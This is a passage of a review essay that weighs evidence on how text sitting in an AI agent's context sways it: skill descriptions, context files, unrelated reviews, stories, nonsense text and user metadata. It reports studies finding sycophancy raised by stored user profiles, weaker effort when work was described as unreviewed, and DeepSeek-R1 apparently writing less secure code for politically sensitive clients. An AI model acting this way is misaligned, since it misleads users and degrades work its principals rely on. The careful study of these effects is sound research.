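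The agreement between the libraries is weaker evidence than it looks, because all three share one run without skills. Suppose that Sonnet finds the right figure a quarter of the time, whatever skills are installed, and otherwise uses the figure that leads to 38.757%. The chance that the run without skills is right and the three runs with skills are all wrong is then

0.25 × 0.75³ ≈ 0.11

A lucky run without skills would produce this pattern about one time in ten. Sonnet had only two regressions with one of the libraries, so at most two of the 94 questions can have gone wrong with all three libraries. That many could occur by chance if a couple of dozen questions were uncertain. The matching decimals add little evidence, because if the documents contain two versions of a statistic, every run that picks the wrong version will arrive at the same wrong number.

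The wording is more interesting because it suggests how the influence might work. But Tank and Nama looked for matching words after they knew how the answer had changed, and the libraries they searched were written for a benchmark where choosing the right version of a figure is a common difficulty. Nobody did another twenty runs without skills, which would show how often Sonnet answers 38.757% anyway.

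Tank and Nama describe a second, similar case, in which a spreadsheet task asks for "the number of the last day" in a range of dates, as a static number. Without skills, MiniMax-M2.7 wrote the expected answer, 10, which is the day of the month. With each skill library, it wrote 45301, the number Excel uses internally for that date, again without opening a skill. The traces with skills refer to serial numbers, number formats and integers. They connect this to the description of a skill called excel-number-format-integer, which also refers to number formats and integers.

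The traces add some evidence here, because the agent's stated reasoning changed along with its answer. However, an agent that had decided to write a date as a serial number would presumably mention serial numbers whatever had prompted the decision. The request is also ambiguous, so an agent might read it differently on different attempts.

### Whether descriptions help more often than they harm

Tank and Nama conclude that having skill descriptions in context helps more often than it harms. On the spreadsheet tasks, MiniMax and GPT-5.4-mini made hundreds of gains without opening a skill, compared with 70 regressions attributed to osmosis.

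This comparison counts a gain whenever the agent hadn't opened a skill, but counts a regression only if there was evidence that a description had influenced it. If regressions are counted the same way as gains, the advantage mostly disappears. GPT-5.4-mini then has 88 gains and 73 regressions, compared with 25 regressions under the study's method. MiniMax has at least 130 gains. It also has up to 109 regressions, because the study attributes only 6 of its 115 to skills that the agent opened.

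We would also expect roughly equal numbers of gains and regressions if the descriptions did nothing. If an agent solves a task 70% of the time, then in two runs under identical conditions it will succeed and then fail 21% of the time, and fail and then succeed another 21%. Tank and Nama acknowledge that they didn't estimate this variation.

GPT-5.4-mini almost never opened a skill in its spreadsheet runs, so these runs come close to isolating the effect of having skill descriptions in context. It solved 65.8% of the tasks without skills, and 67.6%, 66.6% and 67.1% with the three skill libraries. The confidence intervals for all three differences include zero, and together they range from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of about 5. Any net effect of the descriptions on success was therefore small. The descriptions may have had larger effects on individual tasks that cancelled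 out, but one run per task isn't enough to distinguish such effects from noise.

Even these differences are hard to interpret, because the grading program couldn't evaluate some modern Excel functions and marked correct formulas wrong. When Tank and Nama recalculated the formulas in a full spreadsheet program, each of GPT-5.4-mini's libraries gained 42 to 49 correct answers, while the net differences between the runs with and without skills had been 3 to 7 tasks. The corrected scores cover only the runs with skills, so there is no corrected comparison with the runs without them.

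The best evidence for a benefit comes from MiniMax with one of the libraries, which had 62 gains on the spreadsheets, 52 of them without opening a skill, against 35 regressions (p = 0.008). The result isn't statistically significant after correcting for 18 comparisons, but the benefit may still be real. If so, the explanation could be that a description written to address a frequent mistake can contain enough of a hint to prevent it, even if the agent never opens the skill.

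### A planned test of unrequested actions

Lee, Lulla and colleagues (2026) plan to run the same conditions repeatedly, which would deal with much of this uncertainty. Their paper, *Skill Roulette*, is a registered report, a study design published before the data are collected. It describes 20,400 planned trials and has no results yet.

Most of the study concerns how reliably agents open a relevant skill, but one of its nine hypotheses is that a skill's presence changes how often an agent does something the task doesn't request. The agent has to make a small web server read the headers that come with each request. Lee and colleagues will record whether it also runs the project's tests, or adds or edits a docstring, which is a note in the code explaining what a function does. For each of these actions, the agent will do the task ten times with one relevant skill installed and ten times with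 none. Two models, Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, will each be tested this way in four harnesses, for a total of 320 trials.

Like Yin's experiment with the simulated door, Lee and colleagues' study measures what the agent does while working toward an answer. They will count tests and docstring edits whether or not the agent opens the skill, and they say that a difference could come from the skill's description or its body. They will also report how often agents open the skill, but they can separate the description's influence only for an agent that never opens it.

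The experiment is also small. For each pairing of model and harness, it compares 20 trials with a skill to 20 without, combining the two actions. The researchers calculate that this gives them about a 34% chance of detecting a change of 25 percentage points from a starting rate of 50%, and that they would need about 60 trials on each side for an 80% chance. A skill could also increase test runs and reduce docstring edits, and the combined figure would then hide both changes, although the researchers will also report each action separately. A clear positive result would be informative, but a null result would add almost nothing to what is known now.

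### Irrelevant skills and random rules

*SkillCenter* (2026) includes a placebo condition with three fixed skills that match the real ones in length but are irrelevant to the task. This lets researchers tell whether a difference between having skills and having none comes from the guidance or just from having more text in context. Agents given skills retrieved by keyword never did better than agents given the placebo or no skills.

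Loading many skills into an agent's context can make it much less successful. In *EconSkills* (2026), an agent that looks up economic data on live websites completed 28.1% of 360 tasks without skills, 28.3% with five skills chosen by a retrieval program, and 11.4% with a full library of 50 skills in its context. On 210 tasks that didn't directly match any skill in the library, even one skill, offered as an optional hint, lowered success from 16.7% to 11.4% (p = 0.043). These agents had the skills' instructions in context and may have followed the wrong ones, so the results differ from cases where an agent doesn't act on a skill's description.

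Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report the opposite result in *Guardrails Beat Guidance*, that irrelevant guidance helps. They gave Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.6, different sets of rules in its context file and tested it on 58 programming tasks that it solved only some of the time. It solved 50.0% without rules, 63.8% with rules chosen by experts, and also 63.8% with rule files drawn at random from public projects. It solved 58.6% with rules for the wrong kind of programming and 56.9% with rules whose sentences were shuffled. The researchers suggest that structured instructions make the agent work more carefully regardless of their content.

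That would be a large presence effect, but the evidence for it is weak. None of the seven sets of rules differs significantly from the condition without rules. Zhang and colleagues rely on all seven scoring higher than that condition, which would have a probability of 0.008 if each comparison were an independent coin toss. The comparisons are not independent, because all seven use the same run without rules, and if that run was unlucky, every set of rules would look helpful. The customs-duty case has the same weakness.

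The earlier run without rules probably scored low by chance. In the next experiment, the agent attempted the same 58 tasks three times without rules and solved an average of 60.3%. Compared with that average, two of the seven sets of rules scored higher, one scored the same and four scored lower. On a subset of 35 tasks, the agent solved 65.7% with a set of 18 rules and between 68.6% and 74.3% without any. When the agent repeated 17 tasks it had reliably solved, with nothing changed, it failed two of them.

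One rule may have had a real influence. When the researchers removed "Do not refactor unrelated code or add unnecessary features" from the set of 18, success fell by 20 points (p = 0.016), although this result wouldn't be statistically significant after correcting for testing 18 rules. If the effect is real, it presumably came from the agent following the rule and making fewer unnecessary changes.

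### Context files and the cost of following them

An experimenter can withhold a skill's body, but a context file has no separate body to withhold, so it is harder to distinguish the effect of the text's presence from the effect of the agent following it.

Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, tested four pairings of model and harness on two sets of programming tasks. The first set has 300 tasks from well-known Python projects without context files, so the researchers had each agent generate one. The second, a new set, has 138 tasks from 12 less familiar projects whose developers had written context files. On this set, the researchers compared agents given no context file, a generated file or the developers' file.

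The files hardly changed the success rate. Averaged over the four agents, it went from 48.8% to 48.3% with generated files on the first set and from 59.6% to 57.8% on the second, where the developers' files raised it to 62.0%. None of these changes is significant, though the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones (p = 0.038). Other papers sometimes cite a stronger result. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026), for example, cites the study as finding that context files tend to reduce success, which the study's current version doesn't support.

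Generated files increased the average cost of a task by 20% on the first set and 23% on the second, and the developers' files increased it by up to 19%. The agents also took about two to four more steps per task. These increases are statistically significant.

The traces suggest why. With a context file, agents ran more tests and searched and read more of the project. They also used the tools the file named. For example, they called uv, a Python package manager, an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and less than 0.01 times when it didn't. The projects themselves could explain part of this difference, since a file is more likely to mention uv if the project uses it. Still, the agents generally seem to have followed the files' instructions, so the higher cost is weak evidence for a presence effect.

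Gloaguen and colleagues then removed one kind of content at a time from the generated files and ran GPT-5.2 again. Removing the material on testing cut costs by 21% on the newer tasks and 16% on the older ones, with no significant change in success. Much of the extra cost therefore came from specific recommendations.

Removing the overview of the project's structure is a closer test of whether text affects the agent just by being present, because an overview describes the project and mostly doesn't ask the agent to do anything. Costs fell by 15% and 8%, but chance could explain both decreases. The context files, most of which contained an overview, also didn't help agents reach the relevant code in fewer steps. A context file's total length showed no clear relation to success or cost, which is evidence against the idea that any extra text raises costs by itself.

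When a context file was present, GPT-5.1 mini spent steps searching for the file and reading it, sometimes several times, although the full text was already in its context. This odd behavior is hard to describe as following advice, and it never occurred when there was no context file.

The researchers suspected that generated context files do little to improve success because they repeat what a project's other documentation contains. To test this, they deleted that documentation and reran all the agents except Claude Code. Without it, generated files improved success by 2.7% on average and did better than the developers' files. How useful a context file is seems to depend on what else the agent can read.

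Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, also found no measurable change in success, using the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Claude succeeded in 53.3% of runs without a context file and 55.6% with one, while GPT-5.5 succeeded in 58.8% without one and 56.9% with one. The study has only 15 to 17 tasks per agent, and Khatri calculates that it would detect a 30-point effect just 57% of the time, so it can't rule out a moderate effect.

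In one of Khatri's three projects, Claude finished about 23% sooner with a context file, which warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the full set an average of 2.4 times per task with the warning in context and 3.7 without it. GPT-5.5's time didn't change noticeably. Claude's result comes from a handful of tasks and could be chance, but it makes sense that a warning about slow tests would reduce an agent's work, just as a recommendation to test adds to it.

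### Documentation of code that the agent can read

Arman and Molybog (2026), in *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents*, tested more directly whether documentation helps an agent that has another source for the same information. They developed a method for writing descriptions of code files in which one model describes a file, a second model rebuilds it from the description alone, and the original tests check the result. They used the test scores to improve the instructions for writing descriptions.

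They then gave an agent real problem reports about 11 files without letting it see the files. With the report alone, its solutions passed 8% of the relevant tests on average. A description written with the original instructions raised this to 21%, and one written with the improved instructions raised it to 71%.

The benefit disappeared once the agent could read the code. In the largest comparison, Gemini 3.8 Flash solved 33 of 58 tasks with the problem report alone, 29 when it also had a description of about 80 words, and 30 when it had material retrieved from similar past tasks. These differences are not significant. On 15 tasks from the Django web framework, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 9 with the report alone, 8 with a short description and 4 with a full-length one.

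The study's null result is limited in two ways. The largest comparison started with 99 tasks, but the researchers dropped every task on which the agent failed to produce a usable edit in at least one condition. These failures were slightly more common with documentation, so the remaining tasks may understate its harm. The researchers also ran a control to check that their setup could detect an improvement. The agent solved 15 of 29 tasks with retrieved material and 14 with the report alone. They take this one-task difference as a sign that the test works, but they treat a one-task advantage for their own short descriptions, 16 against 15, as indistinguishable from zero. A difference of one task can't show that the setup detects improvements or that the descriptions have no effect.

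Documentation did help when it contained information missing from the code. In a small example, a program checks access rules in the order they were entered, but its designers intended rules to apply by priority, with a refusal overriding a permission of equal priority. Only the documentation stated this intention. An agent that had to add a function implementing the intended behavior failed all three attempts without the documentation and succeeded in all three with it.

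Arman and Molybog report that an agent with a complete description of a file sometimes rewrites the whole file when it would otherwise have made a small edit, and the rewrite breaks something. They attribute the harm from longer descriptions to this behavior. They don't think length is the main cause, because in a separate lookup task, descriptions of 38 and 664 words that contained the same facts worked equally well. A description of a file doesn't tell the agent to rewrite it, so this would be closer to a presence effect than anything the AGENTS.md study measured. However, the drop from 9 solved tasks to 4 comes from only 15 Django tasks, and in a larger comparison with a weaker model, the agent solved 14 of 43 tasks without the description and 11 with it.

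## Passages that give no reason to change the answer

An AGENTS.md file gives an agent a reason to act differently, so a change in the agent's behavior shows little about the effect of the file's mere presence. Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Reading Too Much into Context*, avoided this problem by giving models ordinary passages, such as product reviews, that contained no instructions about the decision that followed. In all eight models they tested, the model's most common choice depended on which passage it had just received. In the best-controlled of their four experiments, which used only five of the models, reviews of packaging and customer service made these five more likely to pick a product that was plainly the wrong choice, even when the reviews criticized it.

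### Keeping the facts fixed

Zheng and colleagues call their condition passive exposure. The model receives a passage in one message and the task in the next, with no instruction to endorse, reject or explain the passage. The wording of the task, its options and its facts are the same as in a run without the passage. Where a task has a right answer, a fixed rule g determines it from the task's facts alone:

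correct answer = g(task facts)

The passage doesn't change those facts, so it can't change the correct answer. If the model picks the wrong option more often with the passage in context, the passage caused the extra errors. The effect is the same difference in probability as the presence effect, in percentage points.

In three of the four experiments, the passage follows the line "Read the following external document." Tool specifications and skill descriptions come without such a line. Being told by the user to read a document might reasonably lead a model to treat it as meant to help, so these experiments test the effect of text that is only loaded into context less directly than they seem to.

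### Reports of failures and successes

The first experiment has 24 tasks about everyday decisions in organizations, each with a more cautious and a less cautious option. In one, the model has to choose whether an arts center should try a new folding sequence on ten sets of greeting cards first or use it on all 80. Before the task, the model receives a made-up report about other workplaces. In the negative version of the report, new procedures worked at first and then broke down with repetition, while in the positive version they kept working.

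Each model answered its tasks in six prompt formats and with the options in both orders, ten times each. Claude Opus 4.7's results cover only 23 of the tasks, because its provider's safety filter interfered with one. The table shows the share of less cautious choices without a report, and how that share changed after each kind of report.

| Model | Less cautious choices, no report | After a report of failures | After a report of successes |
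|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 39.9% | −0.1 | +19.0 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 44.7% | −5.0 | +24.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.6% | −14.9 | +24.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.2% | −31.4 | +13.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.9% | −19.1 | +26.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.5% | −49.9 | +17.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 42.7% | −36.0 | +36.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40.8% | −40.1 | +42.0 |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.7 chose the less cautious option less than 1% of the time after reports of failures, but Claude chose it 83% of the time after reports of successes. The three closed models, at the bottom of the table, reacted more strongly on average than the five open-weight ones, so the effect isn't confined to weak models. But Zheng and colleagues tested the closed models only on this set of tasks, with reasoning switched off and answers limited to one of the two options. The open-weight models' average shift after reports of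 failures ranged from 8.5 to 24.4 points, depending on the prompt format.

It is doubtful that these reports are irrelevant. The model has no information about the folding sequence except that it is new, and the negative report describes how new procedures tend to go wrong. That report found that incidents cost less where organizations limited their initial use of an unfamiliar procedure, which is close to an argument for trying the sequence on ten sets first. The positive report found no clear cost advantage in limiting initial use. Both reports state that they cover unrelated processes and aren't recommendations for any particular workplace, but a careful person might still lean a little towards caution after reading the negative one.

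A large shift doesn't necessarily mean that the model gave the text much weight. If a model rates two options about equally, a slight reason is enough to decide between them every time. Sol could therefore have given the report very little weight and still fallen from about 50% to 0.5%.

### Opinions from Reddit

The second experiment replaces the made-up reports with real opinions. It has 15 tasks on buying or renting a home, wind or nuclear power, and remote or office work. For each option, the researchers found a Reddit passage by someone who prefers it. One person, for example, loves renting because someone else has to shovel the sidewalk. The five open-weight models then chose on behalf of a fictional person or organization.

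Replacing an opinion with the opposite one changed the probability of a given choice by 55.5 points for housing, 39.9 for energy and 27.8 for work. To check whether the topic alone could cause these changes, Zheng and colleagues also used neutral passages, such as one explaining the difference between an apartment and a condominium. Compared with neutral passages on the same topic, opinions in favor of buying raised the probability of choosing to buy by 23.2 points, and opinions in favor of renting raised the probability of choosing to rent by 32.4. The effects for energy were also clear, but the confidence intervals for work included zero.

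AIhub's *The malleable mind* (2026) reports that models' political positions moved towards those of the texts they had read, whether conservative or progressive. More capable models often moved further.

None of these questions has a correct answer, and someone's experience of renting does provide some information. The experiment shows that models adopt opinions they happen to come across, but it doesn't show that they are wrong to do so.

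### Products with one right answer

The third experiment addresses this objection by giving the model a rule. In each of 24 tasks, a shopper wants the cheapest product that meets every requirement, and the prompt says the listed specifications are authoritative. One shopper needs a charger with at least 65 watts, two USB ports and an Australian plug, for no more than A$60. The Aster Q1 costs A$49 and supplies 65 watts. The Aster Q2 costs A$44 but supplies only 60, so the Q1 is the only correct choice.

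Before the task, the model receives three short reviews of one of the two products, on topics such as packaging, labels and the tone of customer service. GPT-5.6 wrote the reviews without access to the prices or specifications, and the researchers checked by hand that none affected which product was correct. Without reviews, the five open-weight models gave the wrong product an average probability of 9.1%. The table shows how many percentage points the reviews added to this probability.

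| Product reviewed | Praise | Criticism |
|---|---|---|
| The correct one | +0.2 | +2.4 |
| The wrong one | +19.2 | +17.1 |

Praise for the wrong product roughly tripled the probability of choosing it, and criticism of it did nearly as much. Changing which product the reviews were about made a difference of 16.9 points, while changing criticism to praise made a difference of only 2.2. Criticism of the wrong product made all five models more likely to choose it, by 3.6 points for Llama 3.3 70B and 25.8 for Mistral Small.

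This is hard to explain as a reasonable use of evidence. If a model took nice packaging as a sign of quality and wrongly let that outweigh the shopper's rule, complaints about the packaging should have counted against the product. Instead they helped it, so a filter that looked for promotional text would miss half of the problem. The mistakes also included choosing products that failed a requirement, not just ones that cost slightly more. Zheng and colleagues' main measure averages the results for praise of the wrong product and criticism of the correct one. On that measure, the error rate rose more when the wrong product failed a requirement (13.5 points) than when it only cost more (8.1 points).

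Simply mentioning a product may make a model more likely to choose it. However, reviews of the correct product didn't make the models more likely to choose that product. They already gave it a probability of about 91%, which left little room for an increase, but a general pull towards whatever the text mentions should still have raised it somewhat. Perhaps any extra text also makes the comparison slightly less reliable. The experiment can't separate these two effects because it has no reviews of a third product and no neutral passages.

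The product experiment is better evidence of error than the one on caution, but it covers only open-weight models that answered without reasoning. Comparing 60 watts with 65 is easy for a model that can write out the steps. Current models might make few of these mistakes when they reason first, but Zheng and colleagues didn't test that.

### False claims about wind energy

In the last experiment, models had to accept or reject nine false claims about wind energy. The passages describe activities in other fields, and none mentions wind power. With a passage in context, the average probability of accepting a false claim rose from 13.7% to 28.2%. It rose in all five open-weight models and for all nine claims. With the same passages, acceptance of nine true statements barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.8%.

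Zheng and colleagues conclude that exposure to a passage can make a model accept a false claim that the passage neither contains nor supports. In their printed example, the false claim is that the oil in wind-turbine gearboxes has to be changed every 500 hours, and the passage is about a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent complete changes of lubricant. The passage is not strictly evidence about turbines, but the analogy is obvious, which makes the result less surprising. If the other passages resemble their claims as closely, the experiment mostly tests whether models reason too readily from one machine to another.

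This also weakens the comparison with true statements. The true counterpart in this example is that geared turbines need lubricating oil, which the models would mostly have accepted anyway. Acceptance of the true statements could rise by at most 11 points, so the passages could raise it far less than they could raise acceptance of the claims. Passages that didn't resemble the claims, like the neutral ones in the Reddit experiment, would have been a useful control.

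### Unpleasant stories and moral judgments

Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test of the same kind in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* They collected short stories about pleasant, neutral and unpleasant experiences, such as a quiet breakfast, brushing one's hair after a party, and being grabbed by a drunk man at a train station. They placed each story before a moral question.

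Each question in one set has a clearly better option, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring them. Without a story, Llama 3.2 3B gave the better option a probability of 96.2%. With an unpleasant story, this fell to 66.0%. But it also fell to 75.1% with a neutral story and 74.0% with a pleasant one, so about 21 of the 30 points were not due to unpleasantness. For GPT-4.1, the probability fell only from 100% to 98.6% at worst.

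GPT-4.1's answers changed much more when it judged other people's everyday behavior as good, acceptable or wrong. The average probability of "wrong" was 55.0% without a story, 61.2% with a neutral one and 86.5% with an unpleasant one. Here the difference between neutral and unpleasant stories is large and statistically significant, so the story's content must account for much of the change. A foul smell that "you" noticed earlier has no bearing on whether somebody else behaved badly. Shaw and colleagues removed extreme stories, such as a death in the family, that might excuse someone from their duties. They concede that moral irrelevance is subjective and that they can't fully validate it, though the case that the stories are irrelevant is fairly strong for judgments of other people.

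### Text with no meaning at all

A passage of random letters can't contain a hint or an analogy. Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, put about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four standard tests. Average accuracy changed by at most 0.9 points for GPT-5.5 and 2.1 points for GPT-5.4.

Results on individual questions changed more than the average did. The researchers asked each question 20 times without the added text and 20 times with it, using ten different texts, and subtracted an estimate of the change that chance alone would produce. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, GPT-5.4 lost an average of 26.2 points on the worst-affected tenth of the questions, and GPT-5.5 lost 10.0. Other questions improved by similar amounts, so the average stayed level. Adding just ten tokens of nonsense also had some effect.

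The affected questions differed between models, with an average correlation of zero between models on MMLU-Pro. A model's uncertainty about a question only modestly predicted how much its accuracy would change, and didn't predict whether accuracy would rise or fall.

Meaningless text therefore seems to shift answers in both directions, while the passages in Zheng and colleagues' experiments shift them in one particular direction. A test that compares only average scores can detect a shift in one direction but will mostly miss shifts that go both ways.

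### Tool results and reasoning first

In Zheng and colleagues' main experiments, the passage comes directly before a single short decision. An agent would usually get such text from a tool call in the middle of a longer run, where later information might counteract or add to its effect. The researchers tested one part of this difference by presenting the reports of failures and successes as tool results. Four of the five open-weight models still moved in the expected directions. Mistral Small became less cautious after reports of failures, the reverse of its usual response.

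The paper correctly concludes that a tool boundary doesn't reliably remove the effect, but its figures also show that the effect became much smaller. Averaged over the five models, the shift towards caution after reports of failures fell from 28.9 points to 8.1, and the shift away from caution after reports of successes fell from 21.1 to 10.4.

The passage's position in the conversation changed along with its label, so the models may not be discounting it because it is a tool result. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, separated position from label by moving a piece of wrong advice around a prompt for Qwen3.5-27B. When the advice included a false argument, the model's error rate was 67.2% if the advice came before the question and 40.4% if it came after the answer options. Moving the advice between the system message and the user's message, while keeping it before the question,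 changed the error rate by only a few points. These results suggest that position could explain much of the reduction, although the experiment didn't include tool results and didn't test passive exposure, since the advice named a wrong answer outright.

Reasoning before answering didn't reduce the effect of the reports on Qwen3-32B, the only model in which Zheng and colleagues tested it. With reasoning switched on, the effect of reports of successes grew from 31.3 to 54.8 points. The effect of reports of failures rose from 24.4 to 30.2 points, which could be due to chance. In all 48 reasoning traces that the researchers examined, the model used the report to support its recommendation, and in 25 it first acknowledged a weakness in the evidence. In one trace, the model described a report on proofreading as suggesting a correlation and not a strict rule, then relied on it to recommend publishing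 after a single proofread. These traces aren't a random sample, and the reasons stated in them may not be the actual causes. But they are consistent with the model treating the reports as evidence, so the reports are a poor stand-in for text that an agent ignores.

Reasoning had a different effect in Zhang and colleagues' study of meaningless text, where asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its loss on the worst-affected tenth of MMLU-Pro questions from 19.7 points to 6.4. Reasoning probably helped because a model can work out the answers to those questions and invented words give it nothing to cite, whereas a choice about caution has no such answer and the report gives it an argument to cite. Shaw and colleagues found that reasoning did not substantially help Qwen3-4B, whose reasoning traces connected the stories to the moral questions.

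### Telling the model to be critical

Warning or reminding the model can work. Paturi and colleagues' instruction that tools are optional restored most of the answers that an unneeded tool had suppressed. Zheng and colleagues added one sentence to the tasks about caution: "When using external information, evaluate it critically." The effect of failure reports shrank by 37%, though this was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.067). The effect of success reports grew slightly.

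The reduction looks less impressive next to the rates behind it, which are averages over the five open-weight models.

| Less cautious choices | No report | After a report of failures | After a report of successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 42.7% | 28.6% | 64.2% |
| With the reminder | 34.2% | 25.4% | 57.1% |
| Change | −8.5 | −3.2 | −7.1 |

The reminder made the models more cautious even when there was no report to be critical of. The gap between the first two columns narrowed from about 14 points to about 9 because the rate without a report fell further than the rate with one. After reading about failures, the models moved further away from the choices they would originally have made.

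Zheng and colleagues call the risk of misreading such a result *baseline-induced pseudo-robustness*. The gap does shrink, but partly because the baseline changed, which isn't evidence that the model uses information better. In the extreme case, a reminder that made a model always choose the cautious option would reduce the measured effect to zero. An evaluation therefore has to report the rates with and without the passage, and preferably use tasks with right answers. The researchers didn't try their reminders on the product tasks, where they could have counted errors.

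On the Reddit tasks, a request to remain objective reduced the difference between opposing opinions from 55.5 to 46.5 points for housing, from 39.9 to 32.1 for energy and from 27.8 to 23.7 for work. More than four fifths of the influence remained. A shift in the baseline can't have produced the reduction, because this comparison doesn't use the baseline. Shaw and colleagues' instruction to ignore morally irrelevant context didn't help consistently, and some models became more sensitive to the stories.

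*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) shows that telling a model to ignore information can improve one measure and worsen another. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, with and without details of race and gender. Telling the models to ignore these details partly reduced the average differences between groups. But GPT-4.1's individual answers moved further from the ones it gave without the details, from an average distance of 3.85 to 4.64 on a log-odds scale. When the prompt asked what it would have decided without knowing the details, the distance rose to 9.24. A large difference in log-odds doesn't always change a yes to a no, but it does mean that the model reconstructed its uninformed answer poorly. Both models came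 much closer to their uninformed answers when the researchers supplied the answer of a fresh copy that had never received the details.

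## Metadata about the user, the setting and the purpose of the work

A harness often loads metadata about who the user is and which organization and folder the work belongs to, and sometimes about what the result is for. In controlled tests, stored user profiles made several models less willing to tell users that they were in the wrong. DeepSeek-R1 seems to have written less secure code for organizations with politically sensitive ties, and Claude Code took longer on the same task when the prompt described its code as training data that nobody would review. These effects have not been shown to hold for models in general, and some tests found no effect.

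Metadata can also be a good reason to act differently, though the same metadata may be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another. *Memadapter* (2026), a paper on stored memories, gives the example of a memory that the user is a cardiologist. If the user asks for an explanation of a new treatment guideline, the model should use professional terms and skip the introduction. If the user asks which treatment a patient should get, the user's profession may still affect the wording, but the choice should depend on the evidence about the patient.

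As a rough test, a fact is relevant if a competent person doing the job would decide differently after learning it. By that test, race and gender are irrelevant to the loan decisions in Christian and Mazor, but a user's preferred date format is relevant to an assistant's work. Metadata that gives away the answer, such as a grading key left in a file, raises the separate question of whether models disclose using it.

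### Stored profiles and agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them too much. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested whether information about the user makes a model more sycophantic. For two weeks, 38 US college students took their everyday questions to the study's chatbot. They asked an average of 90 questions each, which produced conversations of about 34,000 tokens.

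The researchers then gave five models requests for personal advice, with one of four things in context: nothing extra, a synthetic conversation that didn't come from any participant, a participant's real conversation, or a memory profile of the participant. The profile is the closest of these to what a harness loads at the start of a session. Another language model judged whether each reply pointed out any wrongdoing by the user. This scoring follows earlier work by Cheng and colleagues, who used stories from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Even without a profile, models in that work approved of the user's behavior in 42% of the cases where Reddit readers had condemned it.

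A memory profile in context raised agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. A profile didn't significantly change agreement for Llama 4 Scout, but a real conversation in context raised it by 25%. Neither significantly changed agreement for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five models.

If a profile shows that the user is going through a hard time, that could be a legitimate reason to soften the wording. But the scoring measures whether the reply mentions any wrongdoing at all, and facts about a student's coursework or hobbies don't change whether someone in a story treated a friend badly. Some of the agreement may be deserved, since not everyone who asks is at fault, but that doesn't explain the increase, because the request is the same with and without the profile.

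Part of the effect doesn't depend on who the user is. The synthetic conversations, which weren't with any particular user, raised agreement by 15% for Llama 4 Scout and 9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A profile raised Gemini's agreement by 45%. Profiles and conversations also differ in length and form, so the two effects aren't directly comparable, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that information about the user matters.

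Jain and colleagues found more direct evidence of this when they asked Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT 4.1 Mini to explain political topics. Participants rated on a four-point scale how far each explanation reflected their own views. Including the user's conversation in the context raised the ratings by about a quarter to half a point, but only if the model could infer the user's politics from it. Claude inferred the politics of 45% of the participants at least roughly correctly, and GPT 4.1 Mini those of 71%. Participants whose politics are easy to guess may also differ from the rest in other ways that affect the ratings. It is also less obvious that the models did anything wrong, since explaining a tax proposal in terms that a conservative or a progressive finds natural can be good teaching. The researchers accept that deciding when mirroring becomes excessive is a matter of judgment.

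*PersistBench* (2026), a set of tests for long-term memory, pairs objective questions with memories that contain clearly false or extreme views. This is meant to rule out legitimate uses of the memories, since a user's false belief about a subject is no reason to give a false answer. Some of the memories record a strong belief, some tie a preference to the user's identity, and others claim that the user is an expert in the field. However, the designers also left many questions open-ended or underspecified, and a model can reasonably use what it knows about a person to guess what a vague question means.

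Comparing a model's behavior with and without a user profile can also mix up the effect of what the profile says with the effect of having any system prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) tests 13 conditions. The question that tests for sycophancy always comes last, in its own message, so that it doesn't merge with earlier text. In the conditions with a profile, the model receives a one-paragraph profile as its system prompt, but the conditions without a profile have no system prompt. Adding a condition with a bland profile of a person with no relevant views would help separate the two effects.

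### Who the code is for and where they are

Agents that write code often have the name of a company or a client in context. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the security company CrowdStrike, tests whether such details affect the code. The researchers used 50 coding tasks in areas such as databases and cryptography, and added a phrase to the system prompt about who the code was for, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan." They ran each task five times with each of 121 combinations of organization and place or affiliation, for 30,250 responses per model. They ran the open weights of DeepSeek-R1 themselves, so filters in DeepSeek's app could not have affected the results.

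DeepSeek-R1 produced vulnerable code in 19% of its responses without any such phrase, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50%, but it is 43%, or 8.2 percentage points. The company also reports that R1's code was significantly less secure after mentions of the Uyghurs or of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It says a smaller model distilled from R1 often showed even stronger biases.

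Nothing about Tibet makes a security flaw more acceptable, so if the place name caused the increase, the increase is clearly a fault. The industrial control system is arguably a reason to write more secure code, because a break-in could damage machinery or hurt people. A competent programmer who learned both facts would therefore have been at least as careful.

The published figure doesn't isolate the effect of the place name, though. The 27.2% comes from a prompt that mentions both Tibet and an industrial control system, and the 19% from a prompt that mentions neither. CrowdStrike gives no rate for a prompt that mentions only the industrial control system. A request for control software may lead the model to write riskier kinds of code wherever the customer is.

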